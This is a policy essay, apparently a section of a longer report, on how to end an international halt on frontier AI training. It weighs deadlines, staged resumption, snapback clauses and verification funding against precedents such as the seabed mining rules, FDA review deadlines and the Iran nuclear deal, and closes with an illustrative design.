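Finke judges possible ending conditions by four tests. Accuracy means the condition reflects the real risk, even when people try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, which is separate from checking who is training what. Preservation of sovereignty means a state can still get out if it changes its mind. Precedent means earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments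 fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Ending condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
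| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness here covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but also the hardest to write down. Finke suggests asking a council of experts, setting a list of research problems to solve, or requiring a capable model that withstands determined attempts to misuse it, but doesn't recommend any one option.

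A fixed time limit gets a low grade for accuracy because the passing of five years is not evidence about risk. Finke adds that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists can plan their efforts around the end date. Boeing's published dates for the 737 MAX's return to service put similar pressure on the people reviewing the plane.

These are one author's judgements, and some are debatable. A period without AI-related incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke says it is far from clear that such a period under the limits would show that training without the limits was safe. Completed verification is not on the list. It would probably score well on verifiability if the parties had agreed on a numerical test, but no better than medium on accuracy, because it would not show whether the models themselves are safe.

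### Finke's proposal, tested

The proposal combines three of the conditions in the table. The agreement ends after five years. During that time the parties set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which take effect only if the parties accept them. If they can't agree by the end of the fifth year, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state can withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

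Finke borrowed the idea of specifying the conditions later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left restrictions to a later agreement, the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The AI version instead imposes restrictions from the first day and sets the terms for relaxing them later. Observing a few years of restrictions might help the organisation write better terms.

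The proposal's weakness is that the agreement ends by default after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension. A party that wants to resume can reject the proposed conditions and then refuse the extension, without having to claim prematurely that anything is ready. The proposal gives good protection against a party that tries to prolong the halt by dragging out the talks, but almost none against a restart without adequate checks.

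If the parties do accept conditions, the advantage shifts to the party that wants a long halt. Finke sets no date by which anybody must meet the conditions, so strict ones could keep the limits in place for decades. That party therefore has an incentive to press for conditions that sound reasonable but that nobody can satisfy. Both sides can foresee this, which would make bargaining in the fifth year difficult. Finke requires the parties' consent in order to keep out conditions that are too lax or too strict. The requirement may achieve this, but it may also lead the parties to reject every condition proposed.

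The proposal has no dates between the first day and the end of the fifth year, so there is also a risk that the work will be neglected. American agencies took about four years on average to finish the rules that the Government Accountability Office examined. An international body that hired its first staff in the second year could easily still be drafting in the fifth, even if nobody stalled. The two-year extension would help an honest body that was running late, but everyone would know from the start that the first deadline might move.

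Finke bases a four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. If a state outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre for them, the members would need time to stay ahead, and a longer notice period might leave them unable to respond. Four months is shorter than roughly seven in ten of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

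With the withdrawal clause, no default rule can keep a leading state in the halt for long. The state itself decides what counts as extraordinary, as the United States did in 2002, and it could be training again within four months. A default that continues the halt can only make the state leave openly. The agreement may also end before the fifth-year decision, since Gan's baseline halt lasts just under 19 months.

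### Nauru and the two-year rule

The law of the sea contains a deadline that was meant to force unwilling governments to finish a set of rules. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. It has issued contracts for exploration, but nobody has mined under its authority, and its members have been negotiating the rules for commercial mining for about a decade.

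Under a 1994 agreement, a state that intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Authority to finish the rules within two years. If the Authority's Council misses the deadline, it "shall nonetheless consider and provisionally approve" the application (quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). The Council would then have to rely on the law of the sea convention and any provisional rules it had.

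Nauru, a Pacific island state, used this rule in a letter dated 25 June 2021. *Pacific island of Nauru sets two-year deadline for UN deep-sea mining rules* reported that it was acting for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The two-year period began on 9 July 2021. The Council's 36 members must adopt mining rules by consensus, so a single objector could stop the rules from being ready in time.

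The regulations weren't ready by the deadline of 9 July 2023. Nauru (2023) told the Council that missing it was a "direct breach" of the Council's obligations. But neither Nauru nor NORI had yet submitted a mining application, so the Council did not have to decide what the default rule meant. Its members disagreed about that. The rule's word "consider" suggests that they could turn an application down, while "provisionally approve" suggests that they could not. Some also questioned whether they had to act on an application while there were no environmental safeguards, according to Creamer Media's *Deep sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations* (2023).

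The Council set a new target of 2025 and missed that too. In July 2025 it finished its second reading of the draft, which still had many brackets marking wording that members had not agreed on. In March 2026 the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted the rules finished by the end of that year, though she had previously thought they could take several more years. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes the change partly to President Trump's push to mine outside the Authority's system, and quotes a campaigner who counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements. The July 2026 session also ended without rules.

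By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The members were also arguing about how much checking had to be in place before anyone could apply to mine. The African Group wanted standards for inspections and remote electronic monitoring to come first. Germany wanted to add to the list of standards needed at the first stage, while China said the list should not grow indefinitely. The parties to an AI agreement would have the same argument about its verification standard, and a deadline would not help settle it.

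The Metals Company has meanwhile sought a permit from the United States, which does not belong to the Authority. In January 2026 the United States streamlined its own permits for mining in international waters. The company's American subsidiary applied the next day, for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres that partly overlaps areas covered by the Authority's exploration contracts. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reported in late October that the application had passed its first review and that the company expected the process to finish by the first quarter of 2027.

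The Authority began investigating whether NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga had broken their contracts, and both companies responded by suing it. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the international chamber for seabed disputes. The Council still extended NORI's exploration contract in July 2026, according to *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (PINA, 2026; Naoero is Nauru's own name for itself).

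Nauru's deadline did focus attention. The Council held three rounds of talks in 2022, and its members would presumably have moved more slowly without a deadline. But it produced neither the rules nor a mine. Many governments regarded mining without rules as unacceptable, and the wording was vague enough for them to avoid it. A lapse in an AI agreement would be harder to avoid, because a developer whose legal restriction has expired doesn't need anyone's approval to start training. Drafters should still expect governments to look for a way around any default they think dangerous, and the disappointed side to leave if they find one.

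Missing the deadline also made it harder to gather the evidence that good rules depend on. The chair of the Authority's technical commission said in July 2026 that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. Exploration budgets fund many of the environmental studies that regulators need. Developers could similarly stop funding verification research if they saw no prospect of a restart, which is a fair argument for giving them some dates to work towards.

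### Drug approvals just before the deadline

American drug regulation offers better evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them partly to hire reviewers and in return aims to finish its reviews by set dates. In 2008 its target was to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. Probably neither the fees nor the deadlines would have achieved this alone.

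On paper, the FDA's deadline for deciding on a drug is fairly safe, because the drug stays off the market until the agency decides, even if it misses the date. The agency can also meet the deadline by refusing approval or asking for more evidence.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched together in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared what happened on the market to drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines and to drugs approved at any other time.

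The drugs approved just before the deadline had done worse. Their odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Their odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind the FDA requires, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The odds that the manufacturer would discontinue at least one dosage form were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5). These intervals are very wide because few drugs had serious problems, so the data are consistent with both modest and very large differences.

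The FDA immediately objected that it could not reproduce the study's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the agency's drug centre, said its data differed substantially from the study's. He also pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. This suggests that drugs approved at other times may be an unusual comparison group, but it doesn't refute the study, which compared rates.

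In July Carpenter acknowledged mistakes that the FDA had found, said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and published revised figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of being flagged for severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so moving three or four from one group to the other could change the result considerably. Carpenter maintained that the conclusion still held. In 2012 he and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

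Even a solid association would leave the cause uncertain. Drugs that raise difficult safety questions take longer to review, so riskier drugs may be more likely to reach the deadline even if the deadline itself adds no risk. The comparison group includes drugs that took even longer and were approved after the deadline, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But it also includes easy cases that the FDA approved early. Because the deadlines were not assigned at random, the two explanations are hard to separate.

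A deadline could still plausibly make reviewers hurry, even if they are free to refuse approval. The FDA is under pressure to meet its targets because companies complain when it misses them and Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years. A panel judging AI verification would face more pressure than the FDA does. Its mistakes would also be harder to correct, because the FDA can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market, but nobody can recall a model once it has been copied.

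### Which dates to set

The earliest deadline should be for funding. On 31 May 2023, less than six weeks before Nauru's two years ran out, the Seabed Authority had $548 in its fund for helping developing countries attend the Council. The fund had recently received $13,500 from three companies with exploration contracts, including NORI (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–28 July 2023*, 2023). Some of the governments expected to agree on the rules thus depended partly on companies that hoped to mine for their travel costs. If the parties to an AI halt must pay for each year's verification work before that year starts, they will discover any shortfall while there is still time to fix it, and the shortfall can't put pressure on the panel to approve a system.

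A deadline to report is nearly as safe. The certifying body could have to publish, every six months, which tests it has run, how many hidden training runs the inspectors missed and which parts of the system are unfinished. Such reports would have exposed the stalled elements of the whaling scheme years before the talks collapsed. This deadline also needs a default that applies if it is missed. The law of the sea convention calls for a general review of the seabed regime every five years, but in 2026 the Authority's members again postponed one that was long overdue. An AI agreement could provide that if the body's report is late, the teams who ran the tests publish their results themselves, leaving out only the details that would help someone cheat.

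A deadline to vote can do more, because it makes people commit themselves. The halt should continue if the vote fails, and a refusal with reasons should count as meeting the deadline. The date must not shorten the tests. If the full test takes 18 weeks and the vote is on 1 June, the builders have to submit the finished system by late January or wait for the next vote. A late submission then delays the builders without reducing the inspectors' testing time.

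The panel also needs a way to postpone a vote when new evidence arrives late, as the FDA can when a company submits a major amendment near the end of a review. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking one set of defences against misuse of an AI model, and none fully broke them. The developers then opened the test to the public, and several people fully broke the defences within five days. A panel voting between the two tests would have approved defences that were about to fail.

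Votes every six months are probably frequent enough. At that interval, the five-member panel's wrongful refusals would extend the halt by about two months on average. Monthly votes would cut that delay to about ten days, but they would also raise the chance of approving an inadequate system within a year from 1.3 to 7.8 per cent, assuming the votes are independent. Even if one member always refuses, voting every six months would keep the average needless delay to about nine months.

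That limit applies to a member of a technical panel, who can be outvoted, but a leading government whose consent is required can refuse at every vote. Votes scheduled twice a year can at least make it refuse in public and say which test the system failed.

A deadline to resume is the only one of these that forces a restart, so it alone can allow frontier training to resume with no working checks in place. It is hard to justify unless the checks are very likely to be ready even if the deadline passes without approval, and nobody can know that when they sign. However, some governments may refuse to join a halt with no end date, and a halt with a poor ending could still be better than none. In that case, the date should fall well after the work is expected to finish, with several votes before it. Negotiators can also combine a date with a finding, as in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where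 some restrictions were due to end after eight years, or earlier if inspectors reached a favourable conclusion. The possibility of an earlier end gives those who want to resume an incentive to help with the checks, but most of that incentive disappears as the date approaches.

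## How can every side be given a reason to finish the work properly?

Deadlines don't change most of the incentives. Even on the morning of the vote, a developer still gains from an early restart and a campaigner from a late one. Negotiators can also change what each side receives as the work goes on, so that each gains more from careful checks than from hurried or unfinished ones. This is difficult because measures that discourage haste often encourage delay, and vice versa.

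### Lifting the halt in steps

Under staged resumption, governments lift the halt in steps, each of which depends on inspectors showing that one part of verification works. Finke imagines raising the limit on training operations gradually, with a condition for each increase. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would instead cap how capable models may be, and the United States and China would raise the cap together at the same rate.

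Splitting the restart into steps makes a false claim less attractive. In an earlier example, deterring a premature claim for a restart worth 10 took a penalty of about 4.3. With five steps worth 2 each, a penalty of about 0.9 is enough. A failed claim may already carry that penalty, because it delays the remaining steps. At the last step there are no later steps to delay, so it is worth keeping a later approval in reserve, such as the yearly renewal of developers' licences.

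Restarting in steps also reduces one kind of delay, since a cautious government may accept a small increase when it would refuse a full restart. But each step is another decision that somebody can block. If the five-member panel described earlier wrongly holds up each decision by about two months on average, five decisions in a row would add more than ten months of delay, even if nobody stalls.

Leading developers would dislike a shared ceiling. A company that could train a model ten times over it would be held to the same limit as one that can barely reach it, so its rivals would catch up while it waits. Campaigners would object that each step makes the next one look normal. They have a point, because customers will come to depend on every new model. If the first step lets developers train models that sell well, they may also stop lobbying for the inspectors' budget.

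A ceiling on capability, unlike a limit on operations, does not loosen as algorithms improve, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until they have trained it.

### Going back a step

A snapback clause quickly restores the earlier restrictions if someone breaks the terms. It should make cautious parties more willing to agree to a step, because they can withdraw it, but it may also make them careless. An official who would want 89 trials before a permanent restart might settle for 29 after hearing that the decision is reversible.

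The decision to end the halt is only partly reversible. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that containing dangerous capabilities could be prohibitively difficult and that it would be far easier to avoid training dangerous models. A snapback can stop the next training run, but it doesn't remove the weights of models already trained.

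Plan A builds a snapback into the hardware. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's new data centres would be in Canada. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the planners expect that if the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move in and China would destroy its own chips before losing them. They call this mutually assured compute destruction.

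The planners need something this drastic because both countries keep building data centres during the deal. Forethought calls the extra chips "dry tinder", since a race that restarted after the deal collapsed would have far more computing power. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. If a rapid takeoff was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up changes little, but if the risk was 10 per cent, the extra chips could raise it substantially.

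A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A gives the two governments no agreed way to settle a dispute short of destroying each other's chips. Radar can show a missile launch, whereas evidence of dangerous AI work would depend on the judgement of experts, who often disagree. The post adds that a state whose economy relied less on chips might start destroying them to gain an advantage. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres would invite pre-emptive attack, seizure or hasty destruction in a false alarm. One of Plan A's authors replied to the forum post that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the status quo, and invited the critic to suggest a better one.

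A smaller snapback would be more believable, because a government is more likely to carry out a threat if doing so wouldn't ruin it. The clause could return everyone to the previous limit for 90 days while a panel examines the evidence. Investors in a half-finished training run would still object, and a rival could raise false alarms to interrupt it. A 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month means about a one in five chance of at least one in a year.

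### Iran's rewards for verified steps

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the relief would come only after Iran had removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, and taken the core out of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for bombs. On 16 January 2016, 90 days after the deal formally took effect, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had done all this. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted many of their nuclear-related sanctions the same day, and Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within a year.

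The promise of sanctions relief almost certainly sped up Iran's work. The relief was large and close, and President Rouhani wanted to show results before parliamentary elections that February. The steps were also physical and easy to count. AI verification would go more slowly under the same incentives, because engineers would still have to invent some of the tools for checking AI, whereas Iran had to dismantle machines.

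The timetable worked less well for an inquiry into Iran's past weapons research. Sanctions relief required Iran to answer the inspectors' questions by October 2015, whether or not the answers satisfied them. That December the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003 and done some further work after that. Its board closed the inquiry two weeks later. Critics complained that Iranian staff had collected some of the samples at a military site without inspectors present. In 2018 Israel revealed documents from a secret Iranian archive that described the weapons work in much more detail than Iran had disclosed.

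Governments that wanted the deal with Iran had a reason to accept weak answers. Those who closed the inquiry could reply that limiting the current programme mattered more than getting a confession, and that the IAEA's report had hardly cleared Iran. Negotiators of an AI halt would also be under pressure to accept weak answers if one unexplained data centre were all that was delaying a restart.

A later set of rewards was due after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, and by the time the eight years ended in October 2023, the deal had largely broken down. UN restrictions on Iran's missiles lapsed on schedule, but Britain and the EU kept sanctions they had been due to lift, because Iran was no longer meeting its commitments.

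President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year before it began exceeding them. A reward that the next president can cancel is worth less from the day the deal is signed, so the parties to an AI halt would do well to deliver each benefit soon after the step that earns it.

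Under the deal's snapback clause, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The clause would have expired three weeks after that, which gave the three governments a reason not to wait for further talks. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

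None of this returned Iran's nuclear programme to its 2016 state. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, when the deal had allowed only 3.67 per cent. In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the key sites and could not say what had happened to the material. Iran told the agency that inspections would not resume under the threat of American attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. A snapback clause can restore sanctions on a fixed day, but that can't undo uranium enrichment or the training of an AI model.

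### A monitoring network without a treaty

Most of the checks planned under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty exist, though the treaty offers hardly any reward for finishing them. It opened for signature in 1996 but needs ratification by 44 named countries before it takes effect. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories still set up a preparatory body in Vienna and gave it a regular budget, now about $130 million a year.

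That body has completed more than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, which record underground shocks, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, when much of the network was still unbuilt.

Engineers were paid whether or not the treaty took effect, which protected the work from neglect. The data were also immediately useful, for tsunami warnings among other things, so governments that doubted the treaty had another reason to keep paying. Even so, the work has taken more than 25 years, and on-site inspections cannot start until the treaty is in force. The network also hasn't brought the ratifications the treaty still needs. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that nobody could verify it. That argument is much weaker now, but the Senate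 has not voted again.

Opening a new seismic station for the test ban did not oblige anyone to do anything. In an AI halt, completing the last part of the verification system could trigger the restart, so some governments would have a reason to withhold money for it. An AI verification body would therefore need advance funding even more than the test-ban body did. Legislatures would object because they like to review budgets every year, and their objection would have some merit, since staff with secure funding have less need to hurry.

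### Engineers, money and penalties

Developers could lend engineers and hardware to the verification body but would have no say in which tests it runs or what it publishes. To protect developers' secrets, Amodo suggests that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, and that developers withhold model weights, training data and customers' data.

This would speed up the work, but engineers on loan would learn the system's weak points and might steer its design towards their own company's chips. Trailing developers would fear that most, while campaigners would object to companies helping to build their own supervision. The verification body could reduce the risk by keeping these engineers off the team that attacks the system. It should also ensure that what a company pays doesn't depend on the findings, because a levy that ended on approval would give developers another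 reason to want it early.

Penalties for false claims can also delay the work. If failing a test carries a heavy penalty, honest builders will wait until they are nearly certain of passing. It is better to treat failure and deceit differently. A builder whose system fails could wait for the next vote, while one that concealed a known flaw would lose its place in the next step. The engineers who had to sign the declarations would probably object, and some would refuse to sign.

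Obstruction is harder to penalise because it looks so much like caution. One option is to penalise the delay itself, whatever its cause. Suppose the slow-walker in the earlier example, which gained 2 from each month of delay, forgoes a benefit worth 3 for each month that inspectors lack access to its data centres. It now loses 1 a month by stalling, and nobody has to prove that it stalled on purpose. An honest government with a slow bureaucracy would forgo the same benefit, which is unfair and may keep some governments from signing.

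### Something for the states that are behind

The benefit could be a share in what AI produces. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future wealth from AI. Scher and colleagues propose offering member states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions on states that stay out.

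The timing of these benefits matters as much as their size. A state that received a monthly payment for as long as the halt lasted would have a good reason to prolong it. Paying when each step is complete removes that reason, but it gives the recipient a reason to want the system to pass its test, whether or not it works.

Friedman doubts that the two leading states could agree on terms. To attract China, Plan A offers it American algorithms and time to catch up, which he thinks are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Scher and colleagues admit that their own treaty would give up the American lead.

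China may also want the deal less than its designers assume. The critical forum post points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and may not feel threatened by an American lead in AI of about eight months. A Plan A author replied that whichever side was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. If so, the terms each side will accept could change during the halt, which is a reason to use small benefits that the parties can adjust.

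Friedman prefers narrow obligations and reversible concessions. One of his suggestions, conditional relief from export controls, would suit a staged restart. At each step, the United States could license enough chip sales to keep China's share of computing power constant. If the United States has nine times China's computing power, as Parrack estimates, China would get one new chip for every nine that the United States added, so the absolute gap would keep growing. American opponents would say that Washington could stop further sales but couldn't recover the chips it had already sold.

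### Safety research during the halt

Safety research lets every side gain something from the months of waiting, and in Gan's model a matching commitment to it makes the agreement last longer. It also addresses whether the models are safe, which verification leaves open. *A short summary of AI 2040* criticises Plan A for saying too little about how to reward this research, even though the plan succeeds only if somebody solves alignment.

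The main danger is that the safety research restarts AI development under another name. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a developer could describe much of its ordinary product work as safety. The parties could limit the computing power for safety research and require researchers to publish their results. Developers would object to publishing, and some campaigners would object that it spreads any advances the research produces. The researchers would also become another group whose funding depended on the halt, so the verification panel shouldn't rely on them alone.

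### Tools that serve both purposes

Campaigners who want a long halt could have their own reason to finish verification, because some of the tools for checking resumed training also make the halt more secure. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists ways to check that nobody uses chips for forbidden training. They include inspectors, cameras, power measurements, mechanisms on the chips, and rerunning jobs a data centre has declared.

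In the last of these, a data centre declares during a halt that its chips are answering customers' questions, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether they get the same outputs. After a restart, it declares an authorised training run, and inspectors can similarly rerun short stretches of the training. A campaigner who held up this work to postpone the restart would also leave the halt easier to cheat and, if Gan is right about the cost of monitoring, more likely to collapse.

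The overlap is incomplete. Amodo notes that some verification tools can check several rules while others serve only one. Looking for high-speed cabling, for example, helps only during the halt, while checking that a run used only the agreed code and data is essential after a restart but nearly pointless before it. Suppose shared tools account for $700 million of a $1 billion programme and tools needed only for the restart account for the other $300 million. Campaigners have a reason to support the shared tools and neglect the rest, but the restart has to wait for both. One remedy is to have the developers who want to resume pay the $300 million.

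The overlap also fails for the limits on research that Scher thinks a durable halt needs, because tools that monitor chips reveal little about ideas worked out on a whiteboard. Inspectors inside the laboratories would see more, but they would also learn from what they saw. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one person wanted Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asked what would then stop both governments from secretly using an extremely efficient algorithm once their officials had seen it.

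Some campaigners will also reject the bargain itself. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, says in *Mitigating pause failures* that development should resume when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. Someone who holds that view can welcome better checks on the halt and still oppose any rule that permits training once those checks are in place. The overlap argument is strongest for people who think the halt might collapse without better tools and weak for those who think it is already secure enough.

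### A worked design

The design below is an untested illustration with invented numbers. Readers who fear a premature restart more or less than these numbers reflect may want to change them.

The United States and China stop all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The halt continues unless both governments agree to a step out of it. They may agree only after at least four members of a jointly chosen panel of five have found that the verification system met the standard. The panel votes twice a year. In each test, a separate team of attackers hides 89 training runs or other violations, and the inspectors may miss no more than four.

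| Earliest date | What the inspectors must have shown | New limit (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | They can find hidden training in declared data centres and confirm the size of an authorised run | 10²⁵ |
| Month 24 | They can confirm that a run uses only the agreed code and data | 10²⁶ |
| Month 36 | They can find undeclared data centres big enough for a forbidden run | 10²⁷, with safety tests |

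The search for undeclared data centres starts on the first day and uses satellites and intelligence. It comes last in the table because it is probably the hardest to test.

Before the halt begins, the two governments jointly deposit three years' funding for the shared tools, at $500 million a year. Whatever the tests find, developers pay $200 million a year for the tools needed only for the restart. They also lend engineers who take no part in the attacks or the scoring. Safety research continues, and both countries publish it. After each step, China receives licences to buy more chips. If there is evidence of a forbidden run, or 30 days pass without access to a data centre, both countries return to the previous limit for 90 days while the panel investigates.

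Suppose a developer has promised its investors a restart in month 12 and presses the builders to submit a system that finds only 85 per cent of hidden runs. That system has about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing, and a failure means waiting six months for the next vote. A system that finds 97 per cent passes 87 per cent of the time, so the developer does better by lending good engineers early. It can't make the trials easier, because the attackers control the plan. Its best remaining options are to lobby its government for an exemption or to get more out of the training that is still legal.

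Suppose China is catching up through training below the limit and delays the approval of inspectors. Using the earlier numbers, it gains 2 from each month of delay and gives up chip licences worth 3, so it should stop delaying, but if each month were worth 4, it would continue. If the United States stalls instead, the chip licences give China no leverage over it. China could publish the refusals and eventually leave the agreement.

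An inattentive legislature causes problems later, when the funding has to be renewed. If the work takes five years and Congress and its Chinese counterpart forget to renew the money, spending falls after the third year from $700 million a year to the developers' $200 million, and the tools that keep the halt itself secure lose their funding. Developers would have a reason to lobby for the missing money, unless they were earning well enough under the second limit. The agreement could require the developers' levy to rise automatically to fill the gap, though they would certainly object. A step that both governments approve should also take effect without a new law, so that a crowded legislative calendar can't delay it.

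The timetable is optimistic. Gan's baseline halt fails before month 19, so the design depends on cheaper monitoring and on a first step valuable enough to keep both governments interested. The design also can't stop the two presidents from agreeing to skip a test they both find inconvenient, or one of them from walking out, as Trump did in 2018. The snapback does nothing about a secret run that the inspectors miss, and a system that only just meets a 90 per cent standard misses one in ten secret runs.

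Finally, if nobody has a reliable safety test by month 36, a developer could satisfy every inspector and still train a dangerous model at the third step. The drafters could require a separate finding that the models are safe before that step, but this would give those who wanted a longer halt a new condition to argue about.
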